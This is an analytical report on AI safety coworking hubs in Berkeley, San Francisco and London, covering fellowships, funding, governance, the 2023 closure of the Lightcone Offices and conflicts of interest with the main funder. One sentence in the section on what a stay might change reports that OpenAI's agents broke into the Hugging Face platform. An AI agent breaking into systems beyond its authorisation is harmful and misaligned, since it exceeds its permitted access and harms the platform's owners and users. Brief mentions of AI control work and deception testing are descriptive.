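# Shared offices for AI safety fellows in Berkeley and London

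## What these shared offices are and who works in them

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Since 2021, a few shared offices in Berkeley, San Francisco and London have brought together people who work on it for different employers. These offices, called hubs, each house several organisations and training programmes, so a newcomer on a three-month placement can have lunch with the director of a nonprofit or a researcher from OpenAI. Many of the newcomers are fellows, people on funded research or training placements that usually last one to six months. A cohort is the group that a programme admits at the same time.

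A hub provides desks, meals and events, and its managers control who gets in. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues offered residents of their new London hub round-the-clock access to desks with monitors, as well as lunch and dinner, meeting rooms, phone booths, and help with immigration and accommodation. Events can be frequent; Mox, a hub in San Francisco, counted 377 in roughly its first year. Some hubs also provide housing. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes nearly 60 video makers living rent-free in July 2026 at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley, while they learned to make short films about AI risk.

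The main difference between these offices and commercial coworking spaces is that they control who is admitted, while a commercial space rents a desk to anyone who pays. LISA's founders planned to choose members by their alignment with the hub's mission, research competence and "cultural fit". Staff at Constellation, a large hub in Berkeley, assess an applicant's "fit and theory of change", according to its *Program Coordinator (UX)* job description. A theory of change is an account of how a person's work is supposed to lead to the outcome they want. Mox chooses tenants for its private offices by fit and forgoes the market rent. ES and Vaidehi, two community members who wrote a newcomers' guide to Berkeley in 2022, warned that people whom the offices turned down might never learn why.

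### A fellow's stay

Constellation runs the five-month Astra Fellowship. Applicants send a CV and at least two references. In *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the organisers encourage them to find one referee inside the Constellation network, which probably helps people who already know somebody there. Applicants then go through a screening, a coding test, work tests and an interview. According to the timetable in *Astra Fellowship*, applications for the January 2026 cohort closed on 26 September, offers went out on 6 November and fellows started on 5 January.

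The fellow gets $8,400 a month for living expenses, and those on the stream for machine learning experiments also get up to about $15,000 a month for computing. In the first days, the host organisation pitches projects, and the fellow and a mentor choose one together. The mentor, a senior researcher, then meets the fellow every week, as does a research manager who helps keep the project moving. The rest of the time, the fellow works at a desk in the hub, eats with everyone else, and can go to weekly seminars, workshops and table-top exercises (role-played crises). Martín Soto, a former fellow who went on to the UK AI Security Institute, credited "endless conversations" with his mentor and others in the building for much of what he learned. Constellation chose his testimonial for its recruitment page, so it reflects the experience of satisfied fellows.

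Towards the end of the fellowship, a team at Constellation helps fellows find full-time jobs. Constellation expects many of them to join the organisations whose staff mentored them. It reports that over 80% of the first Astra cohort now work full-time in AI safety, but gives no comparison group. The programme asks for applicants who want to move into a full-time AI safety job or found an organisation, so a good share of them would presumably have entered the field anyway.

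Terms differ between programmes. LASR Labs, which places its fellows at LISA in London, offered £11,000 for thirteen weeks in the summer of 2026, plus food, office space and travel. Its fellows spend the first week learning to judge research projects, then write one paper in a team of three or four under a supervisor. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* lets established researchers spend three to six months in Berkeley doing their own work. It covers housing, travel and weekday meals, but pays no stipend and has no compulsory activities. Constellation expects fellows on site at least three days a week because it regards contact with the other researchers as one of the main benefits.

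### The four groups in the building

Fellows are there temporarily, but the staff of small nonprofits tend to stay, which gives a hub continuity. LISA's early tenants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

Employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, form a third group. Some take up a visiting fellowship while staying with their employer. Others come as mentors. Astra's list includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, who take part through the safety fellowships their companies run with Constellation. A few only need a desk in one of these cities, and LISA's founders counted an Anthropic affiliate among the remote workers in their office.

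The hubs also have their own staff. Constellation lists research programme managers, events staff, an IT specialist and an executive chef. Much of the work is keeping the building running, and *Co-working Space Manager* (2025), a job advertisement for FAR Labs in Berkeley, lists duties from catering orders to tours for new members. But some staff are responsible for the hub's social life. In *Program Manager, Community*, Constellation sought someone to shape how often and how well people interact, through the floor plan, meals, office chat and "general network culture". It also asked for the ability to shape norms and values deliberately. Influencing newcomers was therefore at least part of the plan, whether or not anyone in the post succeeded.

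People move between these groups. Aryan Bhatt came to Constellation as an Astra fellow, took a job at the Berkeley nonprofit Redwood Research, and now mentors Astra fellows. Henry Sleight was also an Astra fellow. He built up the London branch of the MATS mentoring programme for new researchers, sat on LISA's advisory board, and now works for Constellation.

### Why small organisations share a building

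LISA's founders gave several reasons why an organisation of five people might prefer a shared office to renting its own room. They argued that researchers who work alone get less done, and that a new group without a wide network struggles to find co-founders, collaborators and first employees. Legal and administrative chores take time away from research. An ordinary office has nobody nearby who can spend ten minutes criticising an idea, and some conversations about AI systems are too sensitive to hold among strangers. Tiny organisations also have trouble attracting well-known speakers on their own, but can do so when many of them share a building.

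Tenants have backed this up in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote that conversations over lunch and dinner had led to several research collaborations, and that LISA's handling of food and equipment freed up his team's time. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, another early tenant, met her first full-time research hire in the office, where the hire had taken ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering. Four of the five people who wrote testimonials also sat on LISA's advisory board, so they were not disinterested, but Rumbelow's hire is a concrete result.

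Money is the more obvious reason. LISA charges long-term residents at rates that depend on their circumstances and has said that it does not want cost to keep good researchers out. In early 2026 Mox was taking in about $100,000 a month and spending about $130,000. Donors cover such gaps, so a tenant may pay less than the space costs to run, and comparing a hub with a private lease on rent alone understates what the hub costs.

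### Effective altruism, the rationalist community and the main funder

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with one's money and time. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do, started in 2007, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least a tenth of their income, started in 2009. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risks, which include AI. AI became a higher priority as longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly in moral terms, became central to EA.

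The rationalist community grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the site LessWrong. Its members share an interest in reasoning well, especially with probabilities, and Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. AI was an early preoccupation for rationalists, while effective altruists mostly came to it by comparing it with other causes. Some effective altruists work on malaria and never read LessWrong, and rationalists who worry about AI need not give away a tenth of their income. But the two memberships overlap heavily, and ES and Vaidehi judged the overlap in Berkeley to be far greater than in any other EA community. They told newcomers to expect blunt conversation and a lot of unexplained jargon. The overlap extended to the offices, since Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, ran one of the two main Berkeley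 offices that their guide described.

The main funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who directs the couple's giving. Forbes India's *Change agents* put their donations so far at more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health, and traced their early interest in AI to effective altruism, though Tuna prefers to stress the ideas over the label. The funder classes grants to hubs as capacity building, which covers money to bring people into work on global catastrophic risks and support them there. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* describes one such grant, which gave LISA £640,000 over two years for its coworking space. Some of the funder's employees also mentor fellows, and 13 of the 34 mentors on Astra's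 list for strategy and governance work at Coefficient Giving. A fellow may therefore get weekly advice from an employee of the organization that funds a good part of the field the fellow hopes to join.

### The hubs by city

Berkeley had the first of these offices. The Lightcone Offices ran there from 2021 to 2023, and Constellation was open by the summer of 2022. FAR Labs followed in March 2023 with about 30 members at first, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, and Lighthaven was hosting fellowship programmes by 2025. LISA opened in London in September 2023. Mox opened in February 2025 in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their offices. In *Fundraising for Mox*, its founder, Austin, recalls wondering why all the hubs were on the other side of the bay. His notes for the project, *Thoughts on running an office & community space in San Francisco*,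 describe FAR Labs as mainly a coworking space, Constellation as mainly an office, and Lighthaven as mainly an events venue. In 2026 Constellation reported over 200 people a week and Mox 50 to 80 on a typical day, while FAR Labs had a little over 40 people at the end of 2025.

### What a stay might change

The rest of this report is about whether working in a hub changes whom fellows know and what they think about AI, and whether it ties them to effective altruism (EA). Xataka's *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, places Constellation at the centre of an EA-linked network. The hubs are fairly open about some of their EA links. Mox calls itself San Francisco's primary EA community space, and LISA's 2026 calendar listed a fireside chat with William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can.

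Both questions are hard to answer for the same reason, which a running club can illustrate. Its members run more than their neighbours, partly because people who already liked running were more likely to join (a selection effect). The club itself may also lead them to run more, since it is harder to stay at home when friends are waiting (a socialisation effect). Measuring how far members run at a single point in time cannot separate the two effects.

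Fellows can hold their views before they arrive, and the programmes also choose whom to admit. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) quotes Matthew Khoriaty, who had recently turned down a job at Amazon for a fellowship with the nonprofit Pivotal at a third of the pay, because he thought the world was at risk and wanted to reduce that risk. If a survey found him worried about AI at the end of his fellowship, it would be odd to attribute that to the office. Recruitment can also favour people with existing ties to effective altruism. A jobs board on an effective altruism website listed Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* in 2026, and people who find a programme there are likely to know the movement already.

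Measuring socialisation would require asking fellows the same questions before they arrive and after they leave, and also asking similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. The comparison with those applicants is especially important in 2026. Fear of losing control of AI spread to the general public that autumn, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. A fellow who grew more worried over those months may have been influenced by the people they ate lunch with or only by the news.

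## The Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, 2021 to 2023

Lightcone Infrastructure opened the first of these hubs in August 2021 for people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), effective altruism or rationalist projects. It closed the offices in March 2023, although its staff expected their main funder to keep paying for them. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, and his colleague Ben Pace gave their reasons to members on the offices' Slack in January 2023. Their main worry was that the community they had gathered might be making the world worse. They later published the messages, with figures on attendance and costs, in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

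### A trial run in a WeWork

The team wanted to find out whether people would use an office, so it rented rooms from WeWork, a coworking company, and had them running within three weeks. An ordinary lease would have taken longer to arrange and committed Lightcone for one or two years. Habryka later estimated that the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be. Lightcone stayed because it spent about a year deciding where to go next and often wanted to be able to leave within two months. In March 2022, Habryka and a colleague looked at a Buddhist college downtown that was renting out spare space for coworking. Lightcone eventually bought a run-down hotel, which became Lighthaven, and initially planned to move the offices there.

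AI Impacts, Encultured and FAR (the nonprofit behind FAR Labs) had their main offices at Lightcone. Independent researchers also worked there, and fellows from the MATS mentoring programme, then called SERI MATS, came for two and a half months. Members paid nothing and could bring guests. Visitors from out of town could book a room for up to three weeks in one of Lightcone's two houses.

### Attendance and cost

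Habryka charted how many keycard holders came in each week of 2022 and how many days each came over the year. Attendance varied a lot with the season. The keycard data didn't include guests, whom members brought fairly often, so he thought the true number of visitors was 30 to 50% higher. Allowing for guests, parties and the months outside the charts, he estimated that another 200 to 300 people had visited, for a total of 500 to 600. That implies about 300 people in the keycard data. Most of them were probably not regulars, since Lightcone later commented that about 100 or more people had near-permanent access.

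Rent came to about $70,000 a month, food and drink to $35,000 and contractors to $5,000, or $1.32 million a year. Habryka guessed that Lightcone's staff time was worth another $75,000 a year, which would bring the total to just under $1.4 million. Commenters on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, where Lightcone also posted the messages, arrived at $2.2 million because they treated the yearly staff cost as a monthly one.

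Divided among 100 regular users, $1.4 million a year is about $14,000 each, or a little under $1,200 a month. The figure is lower if there were more than 100 regulars, and higher if some people with access rarely came. At a normal rent, the cost per person would have been about $11,000 a year. The total cost was slightly lower than Mox's in early 2026.

One EA Forum commenter multiplied the monthly costs by eighteen and got about $2.1 million for the whole life of the offices. Lightcone replied that the total was closer to $3 million. For five or six months it had rented two floors, at about $140,000 a month, and had also spent more on food. The offices were open for slightly longer than eighteen months as well. Together these account for most of the gap:

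| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Published running costs for 19 to 20 months | $2,209,000 | $2,325,000 |
| Rent for the second floor, 5 to 6 months | $350,000 | $420,000 |
| Extra food and drink, if the bill doubled in those months | $175,000 | $210,000 |
| Total | $2,734,000 | $2,955,000 |

The doubled food bill is an assumption, because Lightcone gave no figure for it. The $3 million was also a guess, so any remaining difference needs little explanation. Pace later estimated that furniture had cost another $136,000, and expected Lightcone to reuse about half of it. At $3 million, the offices cost about $18,500 a year for each of 100 regular users.

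### Money and staff time

Money was probably not the reason the offices closed. Pace told a commenter that cost had little to do with the decision and that he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept funding the offices at that price. He was only guessing about Open Philanthropy, however, and Lightcone had just lost another big donor, FTX. This cryptocurrency exchange, run by the prominent effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022 and was found to have misused its customers' money.

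Lightcone listed $9.5 million in grants for 2022, covering all its projects. Open Philanthropy gave $4.5 million, the FTX Future Fund (the exchange's charitable arm) $4 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $1 million. The offices used perhaps 15 to 20% of the total. In June 2023 Habryka wrote in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* that money was "quite tight" and asked for $3 million to $6 million for the next twelve months. He had written down most of his doubts in October 2022, a month before FTX failed, so it is hard to dismiss them as an excuse for saving money, though Lightcone might well have had to cut something before long.

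Staff time mattered more, at least to Pace. Lightcone was also renovating the hotel, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a building, and ideally half, to understand how its culture was changing. He also found it hard to experiment in an office, because once people have desks, the host is mostly supposed to stay out of their way. He particularly disliked committing to a whole cohort of SERI MATS fellows for months. He would have preferred to meet candidates at a four-day workshop and then invest in fewer of them.

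Pace was also disappointed in what members did for each other. A few gave maths talks or ran exercises for the whole office, and he admired the teams working on shard theory, an account of how AI systems might acquire values. But he thought few new projects had come out of collaborations in the offices, except between people who already had a long history together. Because he had good reason to hope for such collaborations, his view weakens the usual argument that hubs produce them. LISA's tenants did report some, but neither they nor Pace counted systematically. Pace may also have missed some benefits, since he learned of several when he interviewed the heads of the three organisations and thirteen other members about the closure.

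### Doubts about the community itself

Habryka had built the offices on the assumption that effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and that helping all of them work faster was therefore one of the best things he could do. By January 2023 he no longer trusted this assumption. He still respected many of the people in the building, but he thought there was a serious chance that growing the community did harm, and he could not justify growing it "pretty indiscriminately".

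The same argument applies to any hub, because the value of making people more productive depends on what they produce. Full desks and grateful members are therefore weak evidence that a hub should exist, even though they are the easiest things for managers to report.

FTX was Habryka's most obvious example of harm. He considered the fraud unusual in scale, but he saw similar causes in the rest of the community: a lax attitude to honesty and people pursuing aggressive plans because they expected good results.

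He was similarly worried about AI companies. He believed that people and ideas from these circles had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he would have felt better about a world without any of the three, though he was quite uncertain. He also suspected that safety researchers had sped up the industry through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped make AI easier to sell. As he understood it, Anthropic planned to build powerful models to have influence when they became dangerous. This required trusting the company's leaders, and he was only marginally better at judging their character than he had been with the leaders of FTX.

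In a comment, he wrote that a huge part of what the offices did was to cause people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose speed worried him, besides supporting those companies in other ways. He gave no numbers.

Habryka also thought that the offices might have made the community less healthy. As money and status flowed into Berkeley and both Lightcone and Constellation opened, he worried about exclusion from inner circles, even though he ran one of the two offices. He also gave in to strong social pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward, which he came to think was probably a terrible mistake.

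Many researchers had told him that it was hard to think clearly in this environment, and that they had better ideas after leaving Berkeley or distancing themselves from the core of the community. He did not know whether their work had improved. In the comments he suggested that the main cause was a high-stakes status hierarchy with unclear rules, which made people feel they had to adopt certain views to operate there, and that scarcer funding after FTX had made this worse. If so, some of the agreement among people in a hub would come from caution rather than persuasion. He was well placed to notice this, but he was relying on remembered conversations, and the people who left may have been those whom Berkeley suited least.

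He also said his doubts might have a less flattering explanation. Perhaps he just felt alienated because his surroundings had become more professional and lost things he liked, and he was inventing sophisticated reasons for preferring the past.

### Who got a desk

Pace said he had invited some people because the Lightcone team respected their work on existential risk, and others because they had good standing among effective altruists and longtermists, for example through a widely read body of research, an influential organisation or major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. He said he kept out people who had broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault, and people whom many members would have found very off-putting.

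Over the last twelve months, Pace had made his choices mainly on the basis of people's good standing. A big grant could therefore help someone get a desk, and the desk then put them among other people with grants. Pace had lost faith in this standard. He saw more newcomers who mainly wanted an interesting, well-paid job among nice people. One member told him they often could not tell whether a newcomer asking about research was curious or trying to work out how to get rewarded, since the questions sounded the same. Another person joined the offices to look for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano (a leading alignment researcher), but knew little about Yudkowsky when Pace asked which of his qualities they wanted. They had picked up the phrase from a colleague.

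A commenter asked why Lightcone had not filtered out the effective altruists it disagreed with. Pace answered that the offices existed to support the EA community, and that he could not decide alone who belonged to it. He had tried to act as a good custodian of the community. He avoided some parts of the movement that he considered unethical, but made a point of welcoming people with few connections, such as the first effective altruist from a particular country, even when their work did not excite him.

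### The debate in the comments

In a long reply on LessWrong, one commenter accepted several of the complaints but questioned what they had to do with an office. The commenter agreed that training AI models on the open internet may be a bad idea, but did not see how a building in Berkeley contributed to it. The commenter also thought Bankman-Fried might have done something terrible without any encouragement from effective altruists, and had the impression that people in the offices generally thought speeding up AI was bad. The reply added that some projects could do good even if the community as a whole did harm, and that the messages focused almost entirely on the harms.

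Pace replied with a scenario in which a clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics gains good standing in the movement and gets a desk. In the office they recruit talented people who want to do good, then use them for something corrupt. He expected that if the offices had existed when Bankman-Fried was starting his trading firm, Alameda, Lightcone would have let him work there. This is a good answer on fraud because it explains what the office would contribute. The charge about AI companies needs more support, in particular a rough estimate of how many people joined them only because of the offices.

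Pace also compared the offices to the recruitment department of a large company. Its staff may do their job well, but if the chief executive is stealing money or the product is harmful, they are still helping the company. The comparison works best if the community resembles a single company, with resources flowing from any part to any other. Pace thought it did, and expected whatever Lightcone contributed to reach organisations like FTX and OpenAI indirectly. Someone who sees the community as a loose collection of projects could reasonably keep the office and choose its members more carefully.

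David Mathers, who called himself biased because he had been a philosopher in Oxford when the movement was getting started there, disagreed with the authors about who deserved blame. Pace had listed the Centre for Effective Altruism and William MacAskill's career as a public intellectual among the projects he regretted helping. Mathers replied that both had been heavily involved in work on global poverty and farmed animals, which seemed to him to have gone fairly well. He also argued that if the authors were right that concern about AI had sped up its development, much of the blame belonged to the rationalist groups they preferred.

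The harm done by the wider community depended largely on how much it had sped up AI, which nobody could estimate precisely. When a reader asked Habryka whether he believed it had sped up AI by more than ten years, he called that extreme and gave it a probability of about 3%. Another participant guessed five years on average. A commenter who thought AI much less dangerous believed Lightcone had had a massive positive influence on the field, though he also approved of closing the offices. They disagreed mostly about AI, and better data on the offices would not have resolved that.

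The best evidence that the offices were useful came from people who had used them. One former SERI MATS fellow thought that a summer there, surrounded by other alignment researchers, had made them learn more than three times as fast as before. The effect would be large even if this estimate were much too high. But the fellow was comparing the offices with working without any alignment researchers nearby, so a different shared office might have helped as much.

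Another reader argued that the money could have done more elsewhere. He assumed that the offices made thirty full-time researchers a third more productive, equivalent to adding ten researchers. He claimed that for $185,000 a month he could pay, house and give desks to fifty people in Europe who would otherwise not be doing this work. The $185,000 figure was mistaken, and the real monthly cost would have supported about thirty people. Pace objected to the plan itself. In his experience, people happily accept free money and then produce little of value, and only a few SERI MATS fellows had written great posts for LessWrong. He thought free offices were worthwhile only where good teams and good incentives already existed.

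A researcher who had worked in the offices almost from the start blamed some of the trouble on the desks being free. He argued that more people want free desks than can have them, so managers must keep turning people away, and status decides who gets in. He thought even a heavily subsidised fee would have reduced this. In his view, too many members also worked on strategy, forecasting and building up the field, so conversation drifted to those subjects. He suggested that a new office fill at least 60 to 70% of its places with people who wanted to understand how agents work. Another commenter strongly disagreed, because this could lock in one approach to AI safety.

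### After the closure

Members kept their desks until 24 March 2023. For anyone who wanted to stay, Pace offered an introduction to WeWork, where a room cost between $1,000 and $6,000 a month. One commenter believed that the organisations in the offices had raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone. FAR Labs opened that March, and Constellation, the larger Berkeley office, stayed open. The closure probably did little to stop members from working together.

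In early 2025 a reader commenting on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* asked why Lightcone was putting so much effort into Lighthaven if its previous hub had perhaps been harmful. The reply was that Lighthaven charges for most things, which makes relations with its users less "weird and sycophantic". It mostly hosts programmes and events, which draw in people from neighbouring communities, and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, all of whom the team feels good about supporting. Lightcone still believed in bringing people together in person but regretted which people it had brought together the first time.

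## Constellation: who runs it, who pays and who gets a desk

Constellation stayed open when the Lightcone Offices closed in March 2023. Three months later it got $3 million from Open Philanthropy, which Pace had expected to keep funding Lightcone's offices too. About 20 organisations were using Constellation's Berkeley space at the time, according to the grant announcement, *Constellation — Coworking Space*. Constellation was then a project of the nonprofit Redwood Research. It has since become a separate charity, with revenue of more than $12 million in 2024, and the office is now only part of its work.

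### From a Redwood project to a separate charity

Redwood Research works on AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI models safely even if the models try to get around their supervisors. Nate Thomas co-founded Redwood, ran it for two years and then became chief executive of Constellation. According to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, he chaired Redwood's board while running Constellation.

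The two organisations also taught newcomers together. In an early call for applicants, *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program*, Constellation said it had helped with the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) and with a month-long Redwood programme on the internals of AI models. MLAB lasted a month and taught 75 people the machine learning skills that alignment research needs most. Over 20% of its graduates (roughly 15 people) went on to full-time AI safety jobs, according to *Head of Programs*, a Constellation job advertisement from early 2025. That share is far below that of Astra's first cohort, but Astra is much longer and meant for people who already want such a job, so comparing the two figures is little help in judging which programme works better.

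Constellation seems to have started inside an older nonprofit, Redwood. New nonprofits often start this way, which lets donors make tax-deductible gifts to the older charity while the new organisation applies for its own tax exemption. Constellation's founders set up a separate body, the Constellation Research Center, in 2023. Redwood then handed over $4,341,360, which it described as grant money restricted to Constellation and other assets belonging to the project. The tax authorities' ruling on Constellation's charitable status dates from January 2024, according to Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, a profile based on official records.

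The charity later renamed itself the Constellation Institute but kept its tax number. Constellation now describes the research centre as one project of the institute. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, which summarises the tax return for 2023, gives the charity's address as Suite 1200, 2150 Shattuck Avenue, Berkeley.

Constellation hosts many research groups, so its separation from Redwood matters. An office that belongs to one group has a reason to favour that group's people and its view of which research is promising, and rival groups may worry about this even if it never happens. The separation took a while. Cause IQ still classes Constellation as subordinate to Redwood, and Thomas held senior posts in both, so he would have had an interest on both sides if Redwood had negotiated for more desks or a lower fee. By the time of its next grant, Open Philanthropy was calling Constellation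 an independent research centre.

### What the institute does

Constellation says it wants to reduce three risks: that humanity permanently loses control to AI systems, that AI causes mass deaths or human extinction, and that it entrenches authoritarian rule on a large scale. Constellation divides its work against them into four strategies:

- Mobilization means finding talented people and placing them in important jobs in the field.
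- Incubation helps founders start new organisations and projects.
- Growth helps existing organisations get bigger and do more.
- Convening brings people together from different parts of the field.

According to *Research Program Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from April, Constellation believes that AI safety has too few people and that the field's organisations are not capable enough and cooperate too little. Mobilization is meant to fix the first problem, incubation and growth the second, and convening the third.

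Most of the mobilization happens through fellowships, including some that Constellation runs with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its incubator for founders gives teams office space, help with operations, access to Constellation's network and four months of funding. Olivia Benoit, who used to run the Cambridge hub Meridian, works with these founders and with older organisations that want to expand.

Constellation's events range from a weekly seminar with guest speakers to gatherings for people outside the field. In November 2025, it held a day-long workshop called Unsupervised Learning, where people from industry could hear technical talks and question safety researchers. Its Senior Briefings Program brings senior decision-makers to Berkeley to learn about the risks of AI. Ada Lin, who runs the program, spent more than ten years in civil rights litigation, policy and campaigning. The briefings are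 probably the clearest sign that Constellation wants to influence people who don't work in its office. Xataka, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that people connected to the office have already affected the debate on regulating AI.

The staff page names 33 people, and the size of each team gives a rough idea of Constellation's priorities. Eight people work on research programmes, five work on convening, and two share incubation, growth and talent placement. Another 16 work on operations, including finance, computer systems, the kitchen and the building. Growth and incubation therefore look small next to the fellowships and the office, though people in other teams may help with them.

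Constellation has grown quickly. Its 2023 tax return reported 13 employees. In 2024 it advertised for a chief operating officer who would manage ten people at first (Daybook, *Chief Operating Officer*). The programmes team had three people in January 2025. Built In LA's *Constellation Institute*, an employer profile from 2026, gives a total of 49 employees. The staff page lists 33, perhaps because it omits some employees or because one of the two sources is out of date.

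### Leadership, board and pay

Nicole Ross was interim chief executive in late 2026. She had led the convening team and had earlier worked at Coefficient Giving, GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups and conferences. Thomas is now "Founder & Advisor", according to The Org's *Nate Thomas*.

Constellation's staff page gives no reason for Thomas leaving the job. Alexandra Bates has taken over Ross's old team, also on an interim basis, so Ross could return to it once there is a permanent chief executive. According to the page, the director of business operations works with the institute's president, but nobody is listed with that title. These are small signs that the leadership was still changing, and they don't show whether anything had gone wrong.

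Ross's career connects the hub to its main funder and to effective altruism, but many of her colleagues came from elsewhere. The director of operations worked at the consultancy Gartner, the head of site operations at Tesla, and the executive chef in restaurants around the Bay Area.

A charity's board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and should deal with conflicts of interest. American charities name their directors, officers and best-paid employees in their annual tax return, Form 990, whether or not they pay them. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc* reproduces the names for 2023 and 2024, but without job titles:

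| Person | Total pay in 2023 | Total pay in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| James Bregan | $134,896 | $282,896 |
| Nathaniel Thomas | $99,408 | $280,187 |
| Alexander Beck | not listed | $146,645 |
| William Zito | $58,232 | not listed |
| Tyler Storlie | $3,382 | $0 |
| Eli Rose | $0 | $0 |

The totals appear to include benefits, since Lucido Data gives a lower figure for Thomas in 2024, $274,975. Unpaid people on such a list are usually board members, but the list of names is not enough to confirm this for Storlie or Rose.

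The new charity's 2023 accounts probably cover only part of a year of running the hub. If Bregan and Thomas earned about the same per month in both years, their 2023 pay covers roughly four to six months. Before that, Redwood presumably paid the people who worked on Constellation.

On 5 February 2025, California's registry of charities listed Constellation as "delinquent", a status under which a charity may not operate or raise money in the state. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because charities usually get the status for a late form or an unpaid fee and lose it once they sort out the paperwork. The status alone is not evidence that anyone misused money.

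### Where the money comes from

Cause IQ reports $5,958,891 of revenue for 2023, and nearly three quarters of it was the transfer from Redwood:

| Source of revenue in 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Transfer from Redwood Research | $4,341,360 |
| Other grants and donations | $554,295 |
| Programme income | $1,062,306 |
| Miscellaneous | $930 |
| Total | $5,958,891 |

Open Philanthropy's $3 million may well account for most of the transfer, because Constellation was still a Redwood project when Open Philanthropy made the grant. If so, adding the two amounts would count the same money twice.

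Programme income is money a charity earns from the work it exists to do, such as tuition at a school. For Constellation, the most likely source is fees from the organisations in the building. The charity reported no rental income in 2023, although about 20 organisations used its office. Either they all worked there for free, or Constellation counted what they paid as programme income, which would make sense if it sees hosting them as part of its mission. Cause IQ also lists memberships among the charity's characteristics. Payments for running workshops or training could also account for some of the income.

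If all the money came from those 20 organisations, they paid about $53,000 each on average. That is a lot for a small nonprofit, especially if it covered less than half a year. Such fees would also distinguish Constellation from the Lightcone Offices, which were free. One researcher thought a fee would have made status matter less there. Constellation still chooses its members by fit, so charging organisations does not seem to have removed the need for selection.

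Programme income covered about 38% of the $2,812,000 that Constellation spent in 2023, but that doesn't necessarily make it less dependent on its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Many AI safety nonprofits rely on grants, and a tenant could be paying for its desks with a grant from Open Philanthropy.

Constellation's spending for the year was about twice the annual cost of the Lightcone Offices, even if that spending covered only part of a year. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the tax return covers Constellation's programmes and paid staff as well as its office.

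After the first $3 million, Open Philanthropy gave $3.2 million for general support, which a charity can spend as it sees fit. It also made two grants totalling $16.75 million for Constellation's programmes, including research and workshops on AI alignment, and their operating costs. The four grants add up to $22.95 million. Only the first was specifically for the office, so most of the money has gone to the broader organisation.

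Sources differ on the charity's 2024 revenue. Lucido Data gives $12.6 million and Holdings gives $13.1 million, a gap of only about 4%. Both give $18.3 million in assets, so they are probably describing the same year. The difference may be because Holdings uses gross receipts, which tax returns show before certain costs are deducted, while Lucido Data uses revenue after those costs.

Constellation's assets rose by $13.8 million over 2024. That is more than its entire revenue for the year on either figure, and it must have spent several million dollars on staff and the building. So part of the increase has to be matched by debts or other obligations, and Constellation did not have $18.3 million in savings. One plausible explanation is grant money received in advance, which a charity may have to record as an obligation until it meets the funder's conditions. Another is a long office lease,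 which appears in the accounts as an asset with a matching debt.

Advance payments might also explain why the four grants exceed Constellation's combined revenue for 2023 and 2024, which was about $19 million at most. Some of the money probably arrived after 2024 or had not yet been counted as revenue. Open Philanthropy's share of Constellation's income is therefore hard to calculate for any single year, but it is clearly large. Other grants and donations made up less than a tenth of revenue in 2023, and some of these may also have come from Open Philanthropy. Constellation also accepts gifts from the public through a donation page, *Constellation Institute, Inc*. It tells donors there that many researchers say their work improved, or even changed direction, because of people they met at Constellation.

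### Grantmakers in the building

When Open Philanthropy announced the June 2023 grant, it disclosed that some of its staff also worked from the office. They were therefore sharing a space their employer paid for with people whose organisations might apply to Open Philanthropy for money.

This creates a conflict of interest, even if everyone behaves well. A grantmaker who likes the office and has friends there may find it harder to recommend cutting its funding. Tenants can mention an idea to a grantmaker over lunch and find out what would make a good application, while someone in another city has to guess. People in the building may also hesitate to criticise the funder or its favourite projects, a caution that Habryka had suspected across Berkeley.

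There are good arguments for having grantmakers in the building too. They can learn more about a research group from months of ordinary conversation than from a written proposal, and they may notice sooner when a project is going badly. The field is small enough that most grantmakers and researchers would probably know each other anyway. If Open Philanthropy paid for its employees' desks, the arrangement would be partly an ordinary rental.

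Sharing the office would matter much less if the employees who worked there studied AI policy than if they decided on Constellation's own grants. In the announcement, Open Philanthropy did not say which employees worked there, whether its staff paid for their desks, or whether they stayed out of decisions about the hub. Disclosure is still useful because it lets outsiders ask these questions.

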